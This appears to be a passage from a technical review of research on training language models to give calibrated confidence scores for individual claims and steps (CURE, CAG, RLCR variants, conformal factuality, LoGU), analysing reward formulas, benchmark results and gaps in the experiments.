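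|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% | 53% |
| RLCR (k = 1) | 63% | 42% | 20% | 51% |
| Squared penalty, k = 2 | 53% | 23% | 10% | 0% |
| Log penalty, full weight | 20% | 6% | 2% | 0% |

With the last two rewards, the model gave up most often on the harder HotpotQA questions, as the formulas predict, and sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But these rewards did little harm on the standard version of HotpotQA, and reducing the log penalty to about a fifth of its weight removed the problem.

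Tan and colleagues also compared reward formulas that all give a model the highest expected reward for reporting its actual confidence, but that penalize overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Models trained with a heavier penalty for overconfidence generally ended up less overconfident. Two studies that both use theoretically sound rewards can therefore produce one model that is overconfident and another that is underconfident.

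*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) adds a second score, the model's confidence in its reasoning. The reward penalizes a gap between the two scores when the answer is right, and penalizes confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. On general reasoning and factual questions, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.69 with this reward, compared with 0.22 and 0.66 with RLCR.

The reward checks whether the final answer is right but not whether the reasoning is sound. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, the penalty for wrong answers accounted for the whole improvement in ECE. The extra terms also make the model's best strategy to state a confidence below the answer's true probability of being right. If both terms have a weight of 1, the best confidence to state for an answer with a 60% chance of being right is 0.48. Some of the gain may therefore come from lowering an overconfident model's stated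 confidence.

### From one score to many

None of these methods scores the parts of an answer separately. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to the individual steps of a mathematical solution.

They model users who accept different levels of risk. Each user has a threshold t and sees an answer only if its confidence is at least t. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and a withheld one 2t − 1, so withholding an answer earns more when the user is more cautious. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, this gives exactly the RLCR reward. Putting a random threshold in the prompt worked badly, because the model largely ignored it and declined too often even when any risk was acceptable.

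In the version for steps, the model reasons privately, then writes a solution in which each step has its own confidence and a short explanation. The training data show only whether the final answer is right, so the method has to combine the step scores into one before applying the reward. Wu and colleagues tried two ways:

product: q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

minimum: q = the lowest of q₁, …, qₙ.

Multiplying the step scores allows the model to be overconfident in individual steps. If a wrong solution has ten steps scored 0.8 each, the product is about 0.11, which is suitably low even though every step's score is high. Taking the minimum instead gives 0.11 only if the model scores at least one step at 0.11.

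The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and tested it on 100 very hard competition problems. GPT-5, which knew the correct final answers, judged the steps.

| Model | Share of steps correct | AUROC | Smoothed ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56% | 0.617 | 0.456 | 0.419 |
| Product | 50% | 0.741 | 0.311 | 0.305 |
| Minimum | 54% | 0.788 | 0.258 | 0.251 |

The model learned to rank steps much better without any step-level labels. The confidence values themselves remained poor, since assigning every step a confidence of 54%, the average accuracy, would have produced a slightly better Brier score (0.249) than the minimum version did. A related model, trained to give one score per maths answer, also got better at ranking its SimpleQA answers (AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704). That test used one score per short answer, so it doesn't show that step-level training transfers to the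 claims in a biography.

A reward for the whole answer provides little information about the confidence score of any one claim. Suppose a model gives a true claim 0.9 and a false one 0.2. Swapping those scores would be a serious mistake, but the reward would stay the same because the product, minimum and average of the scores would not change. GRPO then usually applies one adjustment to the entire output. The model can learn which kinds of claim should get low scores only from patterns across many answers.

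Those patterns are stronger in mathematics because the steps depend on each other. One faulty step often makes the final answer wrong, so a correct final answer is good evidence that the steps before it were sound. A biography has no such final answer, and the chemist's birthplace can be right even if the year of her doctorate is wrong. If a biography makes 25 independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, all 25 will be true only about 7% of the time. If the model were rewarded only when every claim was true, nearly every biography would count as a failure, even those with a single mistake.

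A verifier can check each claim in a biography separately, so the RLCR reward could apply to every claim. A claim with probability p of being true would then earn p² on average if the model reports its confidence honestly. But the model also chooses how many claims to write. If the reward is the sum over claims, adding one with a 30% chance of being true gains 0.09, which encourages the model to pad its answer with claims that are probably false. If the reward is the average, ten claims with a 90% chance each earn 0.81, and adding an eleventh with an 80% chance lowers the average to 0.79, which encourages the model to leave out a claim that is probably true. A joint reward for facts and confidence, which Liu and Wang tested in their work on CURE, has to account for this effect on which claims the model includes, as well as for the confidence scores.

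## Training a model to reason about each claim and then score it (CURE)

CURE (Claim-level Uncertainty-aware Reasoning) trains a model to reason about a question, list the claims it could make with a confidence score for each, and answer using only the claims with high scores. Liu and Wang, at the University of Michigan, published it in April 2026. An earlier method, RLCR, trained reasoning models to state one calibrated score per answer, and CURE extends this to every claim. CURE trains the model for factual accuracy and confidence in separate steps, because a single reward for both left about 95% of the scores above 0.9.

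### One question from start to finish

Liu and Wang wrote examples by hand to show the model what to do. One of them answers the question "What is the Pech Merle Cave?", about a prehistoric cave in southwestern France. The response starts with reasoning that goes through everything the model might say and gives a reason to trust or doubt each point. Next comes a list of 16 claims with their scores, including these five:

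| Claim | Reason given | Confidence | Kept at a threshold of 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cave has a famous "Spotted Horses" panel | It is the site's best-known artwork | 1.0 | Yes |
| Three local teenagers discovered the cave in 1922 | This is a standard part of its history | 0.95 | Yes |
| The art includes bison | This could be a mix-up with another cave, Altamira | 0.5 | No |
| The footprints inside are about 9,000 years old | Dates like this often vary | 0.4 | No |
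| The teenagers were André David, Henri Dutertre and Henri Breuil | Names of private people are easy to get wrong | 0.3 | No |

A filter then removes every claim with a confidence score below the threshold, which Liu and Wang set at 0.8. Eleven of the 16 claims remain. A final prompt has the model turn them into prose, with each claim followed by its score.

The instructions tell the model to list every possible claim, however doubtful. In the Pech Merle example, the model lists the claim that the cave belongs to a UNESCO site in the Vézère valley right after reasoning that the cave lies in a different valley. An ordinary answer would never contain such a claim. Such claims are easy to rank below true ones, so if the trained model keeps listing them, its AUROC will look better than that of a model scored on normal prose.

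The filter can also drop a precise claim and keep a vague one. In an example about the 1886 Haymarket Riot in Chicago, it removes the claim that police killed two strikers the day before (confidence 0.4) but keeps the claim that they killed several (0.95). That is sensible when sources disagree about the number, but factual precision counts a vague claim as much as an exact one.

### Four training steps

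Training starts with SFT. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in the main experiments, writes five responses to each of about 3,000 prompts. Liu and Wang keep the longest correctly formatted response to each prompt, and VeriScore checks its claims. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then uses each claim's label to correct the score and the reasoning behind it, without changing the claim. Supported claims get a score above 0.8, inconclusive ones about 0.5 and unsupported ones close to 0. The smaller model learns to imitate the corrected responses.

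The larger model writes the doubts after it has seen which claims failed the check. Its instructions include an example about lithium-ion batteries, with labels that mark as incorrect the claims that lithium ions move from the cathode to the anode during charging and back during use. Both claims are textbook chemistry, but the corrected version still casts doubt on them, on the grounds that the two directions are easy to confuse. One bad example probably does little harm, but it shows that this step can produce plausible doubt about a true claim as easily as about a false one.

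The target scores are also weak because they follow each claim's true-or-false label instead of its probability of being true. Suppose a kind of claim is true 70% of the time. In the training examples, about 70% of these claims will have a score like 0.9 and the rest a score like 0.1, but none will have 0.7. A model that copies this mix without knowing which claims are true gets an expected Brier score of 0.35, which is worse than the 0.21 it would get by giving every claim 0.7.

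The second step uses GRPO to enforce what Liu and Wang call feasibility. A judge model rewards relevant answers, claims that someone could check, and a list of claims that matches the reasoning. After SFT alone, the model sometimes broke these rules. When asked to continue the series "hydrogen, lithium, boron", it listed the claim "The series starts with the first three elements in the periodic table", which nobody can check without knowing the series. This step improved relevance the most.

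It also made some of the confidence scores worse. ECE on biographies rose from 0.361 to 0.438, and AUROC on LongFact fell from 0.655 to 0.598. Some of the later improvement in calibration only reversed this decline.

In the third step, DPO, the model writes four responses to each of 4,000 prompts, and the one with the worst Brier score becomes the rejected output. The 70B model corrects the confidence scores and doubts in that response, as before, to produce the preferred output. Both outputs make the same claims, so the preference depends on how the model expresses its confidence, not on which facts it chose.

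The last step uses GRPO again, this time to improve factual accuracy. Training masks the confidence scores and the reasoning about confidence, so the reward directly adjusts only the words of the claims. The scores and reasoning can still change because the same network produces them, but they changed little. AUROC rose from 0.648 to 0.667 on FactBench and fell from 0.688 to 0.676 on biographies.

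### Charging a price for every claim

CURE's factuality reward adds up the true claims but discourages padding by charging a fixed price, ε, for every claim:

reward = Σ (z − ε).

With ε at 0.6, the value in the main experiments, a true claim adds 0.4 to the score and a false one subtracts 0.6. If the chemist's biography contains ten claims and eight are true, it scores 8 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 = 2.0. Without the two false claims it would score 3.2. A claim with probability q of being true adds q − 0.6 on average, so including it raises the expected score only if q is above 60%.

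An output earns −1 if it has the wrong format or scores below 0.7 on relevance, checkability or faithfulness to the reasoning. An output that passes these checks can earn less: a biography with 20 claims, half of them true, earns −2.0. On a subject the model has little knowledge of, it could therefore earn more by breaking the format. It would earn more still by making only the few claims it has high confidence in, which is the behavior the reward is meant to encourage.

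When the model's output has a broken format during testing, Liu and Wang let it try again up to three times, then discard the prompt if no output is valid. They don't report how many prompts they discarded. If those were mostly hard ones, CURE's results look better than they should.

### Why one reward for facts and confidence failed

Liu and Wang first tried to train both at once by adding a calibration term to the reward:

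reward = Σ (z + 1 − (z − p)² − ε).

They give no separate value of ε for these runs. If it was 0.6 there too, the formula has a serious flaw:

| Claim | Reward |
|---|---|
| True, scored 1 | 1.4 |
| True, scored 0.8 | 1.36 |
| False, scored 1 | −0.6 |
| False, scored 0 | 0.4 |

A false claim with a score of 0 earns 1 − ε, which is 0.4. An honestly scored claim earns 0.4 + q² on average, so every claim has a positive expected reward, however unlikely it is to be true. Raising ε to 1.36 would have restored the 60% cutoff. Tan and colleagues proved that this combination of rewards is safe for a single answer, but here the model also decides how many claims to make.

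Nearly all the scores ended up close to 1, although the flaw should have led the model to pad its answers with claims scored near 0. Perhaps the model rarely wrote very low scores to begin with, and true claims with high scores received much larger rewards. So the flaw makes this a poor test of joint rewards, but it doesn't explain the overconfidence.

These are the results on FactBench. "Samples" is the number of responses per prompt that GRPO compares.

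| Training after the feasibility step | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| Joint reward, 4 samples | 82.2% | 0.181 | 0.198 | 0.608 |
| Joint reward, 8 samples | 83.2% | 0.165 | 0.181 | 0.612 |
| Joint reward, 16 samples | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.192 | 0.620 |
| Joint reward, 16 samples, reweighted | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.621 |
| GRPO for calibration only, 16 samples, reweighted | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.197 | 0.602 |
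| DPO for calibration | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| DPO, then GRPO for facts (CURE) | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

With 8 or 16 samples, the joint runs had better Brier scores than CURE, and the reweighted run was close to CURE on both accuracy and ECE, so saying that the joint runs "failed" overstates the result. CURE's clear advantage is in AUROC (0.667 against 0.621), which measures how well the scores rank claims rather than how well calibrated they are. Better ranking matters for a method that filters claims by score.

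Liu and Wang give two reasons for the overconfidence. One is that true claims increasingly outnumber false ones during training, which pushes the scores up. But if 84% of claims are true, the best single score to give every claim under a squared penalty is 0.84, not 0.99. The imbalance alone would therefore produce lower scores than they saw.

The reward provides little incentive to correct the model's scores. Giving every claim 0.99 instead of 0.84 lowers the reward by only 0.15², or about 0.02 per claim. That adds up to 0.45 over 20 claims, while one more true claim adds 1.4. The reweighting was meant to help by counting errors on false claims more heavily, but it also changes which score is best. With full balancing, the best score for a claim with an average chance of being true is about 0.5, even when that chance is 84%.

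The other reason they give is that GRPO is too coarse, because it compares whole responses that make different claims. As evidence, they show that the calibration part of the reward rose and fell with the factual part throughout training. But once every score is 1, the two parts have to match, because 1 − (z − 1)² equals z when z is 0 or 1. The matching curves confirm that the scores collapsed but don't show that GRPO caused the collapse.

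The run that used GRPO only for calibration is better evidence, since AUROC didn't improve even without a reward for facts. But DPO had an advantage besides its algorithm, because its preferred outputs contained new scores and reasoning from a 70B model that had seen the labels, while GRPO had only a single number for the whole response. Another round of SFT on the same corrected outputs would have shown how much of the gain came from the corrections rather than from DPO.

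A competing explanation is that GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of uncertain outcomes and found that this division caused extreme overconfidence. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and two sampled responses give it 0.8 and 0.9. Under a squared penalty, 0.9 scores 0.03 better if the event happens and 0.17 worse if it doesn't, so 0.8 scores better on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps the same size, so training favours 0.9 because it scores better 80% of the time.

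The effect was large in their experiments, which used a log reward. They trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether altering one gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity in cells. Its ECE was 0.292 with standard GRPO and 0.036 without the division. *AlphaBet* (2026), a project that trains forecasting agents, leaves the division out for the same reason. It extends the result to questions with more than two outcomes and shows that the best score shifts unless rewards are equally spread out under every outcome.

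Liu and Wang don't mention removing the division, although *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which supplied their training prompts, did remove it. The bias may be weaker in CURE because its responses make different claims, whereas Bereket and Leskovec had every response in a group predict the same event. A joint run without the division would be an easy test.

Other work suggests that GRPO can train confidence well if each reward is applied to the right part of the output. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove that improving an overconfident model's accuracy can conflict with improving its calibration. Their method still uses GRPO, but with masks so that the reasoning is rewarded only for correctness and the confidence score only for calibration. On maths problems, it cut Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 and was as accurate as ordinary GRPO. This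 supports Liu and Wang's decision to separate the two goals, but not their view that GRPO is the bottleneck.

Maths problems need only one score each, and that method uses the share of sampled answers that are right as part of the target. Different biographies make different claims, so they have no such shared target. But in LoVeC, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to score every sentence of a long answer, and GRPO did about as well as DPO. CURE could combine these ideas by rewarding each confidence score for its own claim. *FARCA* (2026) similarly matches facts to the words that express them and adjusts those words separately.

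### The results

CURE's scores ranked claims best on two of the three main benchmarks. LitCab, which trains a small extra layer to correct token probabilities, did slightly better on biographies, and so did the untrained model's own token probabilities.

| Source of the scores | FactBench AUROC | LongFact AUROC | Biographies AUROC | Biographies ECE | Biographies Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, no training | 0.541 | 0.591 | 0.691 | 0.124 | 0.239 |
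| LitCab | 0.575 | 0.601 | 0.693 | 0.125 | 0.239 |
| CURE after SFT | 0.563 | 0.655 | 0.620 | 0.361 | 0.395 |
| CURE after feasibility | 0.605 | 0.598 | 0.618 | 0.438 | 0.446 |
| CURE after DPO | 0.648 | 0.656 | 0.688 | 0.195 | 0.266 |
| CURE, finished | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.676 | 0.189 | 0.268 |

On biographies, training the model in four steps and having it reason at length didn't beat using the probabilities it had assigned to its own words. Liu and Wang attribute this to the untrained model's low accuracy, which they say led it to give uniformly low scores. That could explain the untrained model's good ECE, since low scores suit answers that are mostly wrong. It can't explain the AUROC, because nearly equal scores would rank claims no better than chance.

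On FactBench, the Brier score was best after SFT, at 0.184, and ended at 0.195. CURE's final accuracy there was 84.4%. If that figure covers the same claims as the Brier score, giving every claim a confidence of 0.84 would have scored better, at 0.13. Training towards scores near 0 and 1 is a likely cause of the poor Brier score, which penalizes each confident mistake heavily even when the ranking of claims improves.

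CURE's headline accuracy gains are relative percentages, so they look larger than the gains in percentage points. The main comparison is with L2RF, Liu and Wang's name for the model from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. On biographies, the reported 39.9% improvement is a rise from 47.1% to 65.9%, or about 19 percentage points. On FactBench, the reported 9.4% improvement is 7 percentage points.

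Liu and Wang copied L2RF's figures from its paper, and the two papers seem to measure accuracy differently. Both start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and use VeriScore, but they report very different accuracy for that model before training it further.

| Method | Biographies: before | After | LongFact: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2RF | 25.9% | 47.1% | 60.0% | 79.4% |
| CURE | 45.7% | 65.9% | 74.5% | 90.2% |

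Amatya and colleagues, who also used VeriScore on biographies, got a third figure for this model, 35%. L2RF and CURE improved by similar amounts over their own starting points. On biographies, L2RF gained 21 points and CURE gained 20. On LongFact, L2RF gained 19 and CURE gained 16. CURE removed a larger share of the errors it started with (37% compared with 29% on biographies), so it may still be the better method. But most of its 19-point lead on biographies existed before either model was trained.

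The source of CURE's own gain is also unclear. The largest increase in accuracy on biographies, from 49.2% to 64.7%, came from the DPO step, although the outputs in each DPO pair made the same claims. Liu and Wang infer that better calibration also makes a model more factual. The filter could explain the increase more simply. If the accuracy figures count only claims that score at least 0.8, better scores will raise accuracy even if the model writes the same claims as before.

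Liu and Wang don't say which claims the figures count. At least the ECE figures probably include the claims that the filter removes. When they applied CURE to the reasoning model Qwen3-4B, its accuracy on biographies was 24.6% and its ECE was 0.256. If both figures covered only claims scored 0.8 or higher, ECE would be at least 0.55.

These are the Qwen3-4B results:

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC before | AUROC after |
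|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 80.4% | 0.143 | 0.205 | 0.512 | 0.661 |
| LongFact | 70.2% | 0.201 | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.625 |
| Biographies | 24.6% | 0.256 | 0.288 | 0.513 | 0.672 |

AUROC rose on all three sets, so the gain in ranking isn't limited to one family of models. The untrained Qwen3-4B had a lot of room to improve because it ranked claims barely better than chance. If its scores were token probabilities taken after a reasoning trace, the poor ranking may be the effect Welch and colleagues described, in which the trace makes its own conclusion easy to predict. Three quarters of the claims in the trained model's biographies still lacked support, so the confidence training didn't make up for gaps in the model's knowledge.

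### Accuracy against recall

CURE has two settings that trade accuracy for recall. The penalty per claim, ε, is fixed during training and affects which claims the model writes. The confidence threshold applies afterwards, so a user can change it without retraining.

Liu and Wang tried six values of ε, from 0 to 1, and five thresholds, from 0 to 0.8. They report that every workable combination gave a better trade-off than the untrained model or L2RF, and that an ε of 0.6 was best overall. When ε is 0, false claims carry no penalty. When ε is 1, true claims receive no reward and false ones receive a penalty of 1, so the safest answer makes very few claims. Recall fell at that setting, as the formula suggests.

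The two default settings are slightly inconsistent. Training rewards the model for including a claim with a 70% chance of being true, but a threshold of 0.8 removes that claim if the model accurately scores it 0.7. The five threshold settings may also offer less control than they appear to. The training examples mostly have scores near 0, around 0.5 or above 0.8, so moving the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 might remove very few claims.

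The trade-off curves also measure accuracy and recall on different questions. Accuracy is an average over FactBench, LongFact and biographies, while recall comes from FactRBench, the benchmark with lists of reference facts. A high threshold could therefore remove most of an obscure person's biography without lowering the measured recall.

### What the experiments can't separate

VeriScore grades CURE on CURE's own list of claims, so CURE can influence how much each claim contains. One claim in the Pech Merle example gives the cave's department, nearest village and region, which another tool might count as three claims. Grading the list also misses any error the model introduces when it turns the list into prose. Running VeriScore on CURE's final text would have solved both problems.

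VeriScore also supplied the labels at nearly every stage, including the corrections for SFT and DPO, the factuality reward, and the final evaluation. A higher AUROC could therefore partly mean that CURE has learned which true claims are hard to find in search results. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* ran VeriScore on different language models for training and testing, but Liu and Wang don't report doing so.

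The most important missing comparison is with a model trained to score its claims without reasoning about them. Every trained version of CURE writes out doubts about its claims before scoring them. Token probabilities and LitCab don't use this reasoning, but they also lack the claim list, the 70B model's corrections and the rounds of reinforcement learning. LoVeC trains a model to give scores directly, but it scores whole sentences and uses different measures, so its results can't be compared directly with CURE's.

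Liu and Wang already have most of what they need for this comparison. They could delete the reasoning about confidence from the SFT examples and DPO pairs, keep the claims and corrected scores, and train a second model in the same way. If its AUROC on FactBench were also about 0.67, that would suggest the reasoning adds little to the scores. If it stayed near 0.60, that would be strong evidence that the reasoning helps.

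## Turning judgments of reliability into the final answer

CURE scores a list of claims, deletes those below 0.8 and has the model turn the rest into prose. Calibration-Aware Generation (CAG), which a team at Peking University and Microsoft Research Asia published in May 2026, trains a model to do all of this in one pass. According to *Only Say What You Know*, which introduces the method, reasoning models normally carry whatever they wrote in the reasoning trace into the answer. A CAG model marks each sentence of its trace as reliable or unreliable, then bases its answer on the reliable ones.

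### How CAG makes its training examples

The examples start from the model's own traces:

1. The model writes a trace and an answer for each of 5,000 questions collected from Reddit.
2. VeriScore labels the claims in each sentence of the trace.
3. A sentence gets the mark "reliable" if the supported share of its claims reaches a cutoff, and "unreliable" if it doesn't. Sentences with nothing to check get a third mark, "nonverifiable".
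4. GPT-5 rewrites the answer so that its facts rest only on reliable sentences. It can drop or soften a statement but can't add one.
5. SFT teaches the model to produce the trace, the marks and the rewritten answer.

The false sentences stay in the reasoning trace, so the model can still consider a doubtful year while learning to keep it out of the answer. In a sample of 1,000 examples, rewriting the answers raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%, and GPT-5 judged 96% of the rewritten answers fully supported by the original trace and answer.

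That still leaves a fifth of the claims in the target answers unsupported, probably in part because of the cutoff. The researchers tried values from 0.2 to 0.6 and got the best results at 0.4 to 0.5. Take the sentence "She received her doctorate in chemistry from Leipzig in 1902", where only the year is wrong. If VeriScore splits it into three claims, two have support, so the sentence scores 0.67 and counts as reliable. GPT-5, which is prompted to treat reliable sentences as fully correct, then includes the wrong year in the answer.

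The paper justifies the cutoff with decision theory. If including a correct sentence gains u₁ and including a wrong one costs u₂, the model should include a sentence when its probability of being correct is at least

τ = u₂ / (u₁ + u₂).

A cutoff of 0.4 is right if a wrong sentence lowers the score by two thirds of what a correct one adds. But the formula uses the probability that the sentence is correct, whereas CAG substitutes the share of the sentence's claims that are supported. A sentence with one true and one false claim has a share of 0.5 but no chance of being entirely correct. A low cutoff may work well simply because the researchers chose it by F1, which rewards keeping doubtful claims. For a model with an F1 of 0.7, any claim with more than a 35% chance of being supported is worth keeping.

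Smaller models get a second round of training, called on-policy distillation. The small model writes its own trace, marks and answer, and at each token the training pulls its probabilities towards those of a larger CAG model given the same text. The small model therefore gets corrections on its own mistakes, which it wouldn't if it only copied the larger model's answers.

### Higher precision from much shorter answers

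The researchers tested CAG on five sets of questions, including biographies and the hardest FactBench prompts. The table shows averages over the five sets, before and after training. The three smallest models also underwent distillation.

| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 → 65.1 | 56.4 → 64.1 | 63.2 → 72.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 → 66.1 | 55.1 → 65.0 | 75.0 → 73.1 |
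| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 → 70.6 | 60.2 → 69.7 | 79.4 → 76.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 → 71.8 | 62.9 → 70.4 | 67.7 → 79.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 → 73.1 | 62.7 → 72.4 | 79.9 → 78.8 |

Precision rose by 8 to 10 points for every model. The Qwen models lost a little recall, as expected from a method that omits content. The Llama models gained 9 to 11 points of recall, which filtering alone can't explain, so the training must also have led them to state more supported facts. The Llama models didn't reason before answering by default, so the researchers first had to train them to do so. The Qwen results are therefore a better guide to the effect of selecting reliable content.

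The Qwen models' answers became 56% to 63% shorter, while their traces shrank by only 3% to 13%. Qwen3-14B's answers became 61% shorter, but its recall fell by only one point. Some of the missing text was presumably padding, but recall also stops rising once an answer has K supported claims, so an answer with twice that many could lose half of them without lowering its recall. If the researchers' calculation of K included the baselines that often refused to answer, K was even lower.

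Those baselines declined whole questions they were likely to get wrong, which did badly on this measure: Qwen3-14B's F1 fell to 44.2. Reinforcement learning with a VeriScore reward did better, at 69.2, but this baseline looks weak. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's average precision by only 0.1 points, whereas *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reported a gain of 23 points for the same kind of reward on its own prompts. GPT-5 both wrote CAG's target answers and served as the language model inside VeriScore for the tests, which could favour CAG.

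Access to sources helped much more than any of this training did. Giving the untrained Qwen3-14B retrieved evidence raised its F1 on biographies from 43.5 to 87.6. CAG added 11 points without the evidence but only 2 with it.

### What the marks contribute

The researchers also trained versions with only one of the two changes, either the marks or the rewritten answers. These are the average F1 scores:

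| Training examples | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 61.5 |
| Marks, original answers | 68.0 | 65.0 |
| Rewritten answers, no marks | 69.7 | 67.8 |
| Marks and rewritten answers (CAG) | 73.1 | 71.8 |

The rewritten answers alone gave about 40% of the gain for Qwen3-14B and 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, so a model can evidently learn to leave out doubtful facts without first marking them as doubtful. But including the marks added another 3 to 4 points, which is decent evidence that judging each sentence first improves the answer.

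It is less clear how the marks help. The model might use its earlier marks as it writes, or the marks might help mainly during training, by indicating which sentences VeriScore rejected. Running the trained model with its marks removed would have been a useful check. Every version reasoned about the question, but none wrote out reasoning about how reliable a sentence was. The marks are direct judgments, so the experiment can't show whether thinking longer about a claim would produce a better judgment.

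Another experiment shows that the answer depends on the marks. The researchers flipped marks at random and measured the length of the resulting answers. Answers got longer when "unreliable" marks were changed to "reliable" and shorter when the change went the other way. The researchers didn't report whether the facts added to or dropped from the answers were the ones with flipped marks. A model that simply wrote more whenever many sentences were marked "reliable" would produce the same result.

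The researchers give very little evidence about CAG's calibration. They report only the gain in AUC (the same measure as AUROC) over an untrained model of the same size that judged the sentences. AUC measures ranking, and they report no ECE or Brier score. CAG's marks also have only two values, so they can't distinguish a confidence of 0.6 from one of 0.9.

### A cutoff with a guarantee

A reader can't tell from CURE's threshold or CAG's cutoff how often a filtered answer will still contain an error. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) solve this in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* by using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses held-out examples to set a limit on the error rate.

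Their method starts with n answers whose claims already have confidence scores and labels. For each answer, it finds the safe cutoff, which is the lowest one at which only supported claims remain, provided the same is true of every higher cutoff. To allow errors in at most a share α of new answers, it uses the following cutoff for all of them:

q = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of the n safe cutoffs,

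where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Deleting every claim that scores below q then gives

P(every remaining claim is supported) ≥ 1 − α.

Suppose nine biographies have safe cutoffs of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95, and α is 0.2. Then q is the eighth smallest, 0.85. If a tenth biography comes from the same pool, its safe cutoff is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places in the ranking. In eight of those places it is no higher than 0.85, so the filtered biography will be free of errors at least 80% of the time. Nine examples can't guarantee more than 90%, even if q is the largest of their cutoffs.

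The scores don't have to be calibrated for this to work, because any error in their absolute values also shifts the cutoff. Even random scores would satisfy the guarantee, but the filter would have to delete nearly everything. How much of the answer the filter keeps depends on how well the scores rank the claims. A reasoning method that improves ranking should therefore let a user keep more claims at the same error rate, which would be easier to interpret than a gain in AUROC.

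The guarantee assumes that the new questions and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning roughly that both are random draws from the same source. A cutoff set on biographies of famous people therefore comes with no guarantee for a biography of an obscure chemist. The error rate is also an average over questions. A system could be right 95% of the time about famous people and 50% about obscure ones and still meet an overall target of 80%, if enough of the questions are about famous people. If VeriScore supplied the labels for which claims are "supported", the guarantee applies to VeriScore's verdicts.

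Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, which also supplied the confidence scores. The share of answers without any unsupported claim rose from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on short factual questions and from 75% to 95% on maths problems, and the filtered answers kept most of their claims. This standard is strict, since one unsupported claim out of 25 makes the whole answer fail, but an empty answer also counts as correct.

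Deleting claims one at a time can make the remaining text hard to follow. Without the sentence that names the chemist's supervisor, "he dismissed her a year later" no longer makes sense. In a mathematical argument, a missing step leaves the later ones without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the method to keep a set of claims that is coherent as well as factual.

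### Saying what the model is unsure about

Leaving out a claim also hides that the model had a guess. If the model gives 1902 a 60% chance of being the year of the doctorate and 1904 a 30% chance, someone reading an answer that omits the year learns of neither possibility.

| Approach | What the biography says | What the reader doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Omit | "She received her doctorate from Leipzig." | Either year, or that the model was unsure |
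| Hedge | "I'm not sure when she received her doctorate." | Either year |
| Give numbers | "She received her doctorate in 1902 (60%) or 1904 (30%)." | – |

In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to say when they are unsure. A fact-checker labels the claims in a model's answer as true or false, and GPT-4o rewrites some of the false ones as statements of uncertainty. For example, "She was born on August 15, 1974" becomes "I am not sure when she was born", which omits the guessed date. They trained the model on the rewritten answers with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train it on three ranked versions of each answer. The best version expresses uncertainty about false claims, the original answer ranks second, and the worst version expresses uncertainty about true claims and states false ones as fact.

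To keep the text readable, the method limits the share of flagged claims. If the limit is 20% and an answer has eight true claims and six false ones, the preferred answer keeps the eight true claims and flags two of the false ones. It omits the other four, so the model also learns to leave out claims without marking the omission.

The table shows the average number of claims per answer for Mistral-7B, before and after both steps. WildHallu is a set of questions on topics people had asked chatbots about.

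| Questions | Correct | Incorrect | Flagged as uncertain, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 17.7 → 12.3 | 27.9 → 6.5 | 6.3 |
| LongFact | 28.4 → 21.8 | 4.6 → 2.1 | 5.4 |
| WildHallu | 20.8 → 18.9 | 8.3 → 3.5 | 4.5 |

On biographies, the model dropped 21 incorrect claims per answer but flagged only six, so most of the improvement came from omission. It also lost about five correct claims, which was still a good tradeoff. On LongFact, the model lost 6.6 correct claims to avoid 2.5 incorrect ones, which is hard to call an improvement, although accuracy rose from 86.2% to 91.3%. Accuracy excludes flagged claims, so it rises whenever the model flags a claim it would have got wrong.

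Many of the flags were also unnecessary. Yang and colleagues turned the flagged claims into short questions and put them to the model. The model failed to answer 81% of the biography questions but only 55% of the LongFact questions, so it could answer nearly half of the LongFact questions about claims it had flagged as uncertain. Prompting alone tended to produce vaguer statements, such as that the model had no detailed information about someone's early life.

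Models that write about different things are hard to compare this way, because the content of each model's answer determines which facts it can express uncertainty about. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the same team, fixes the content instead. Each of its roughly 4,000 prompts names the facts that the answer must cover, such as a film's director, release date and running time. More than 20,000 matching short questions test whether the model can supply those facts. A fact counts as unknown if the model gets it wrong in all five attempts.

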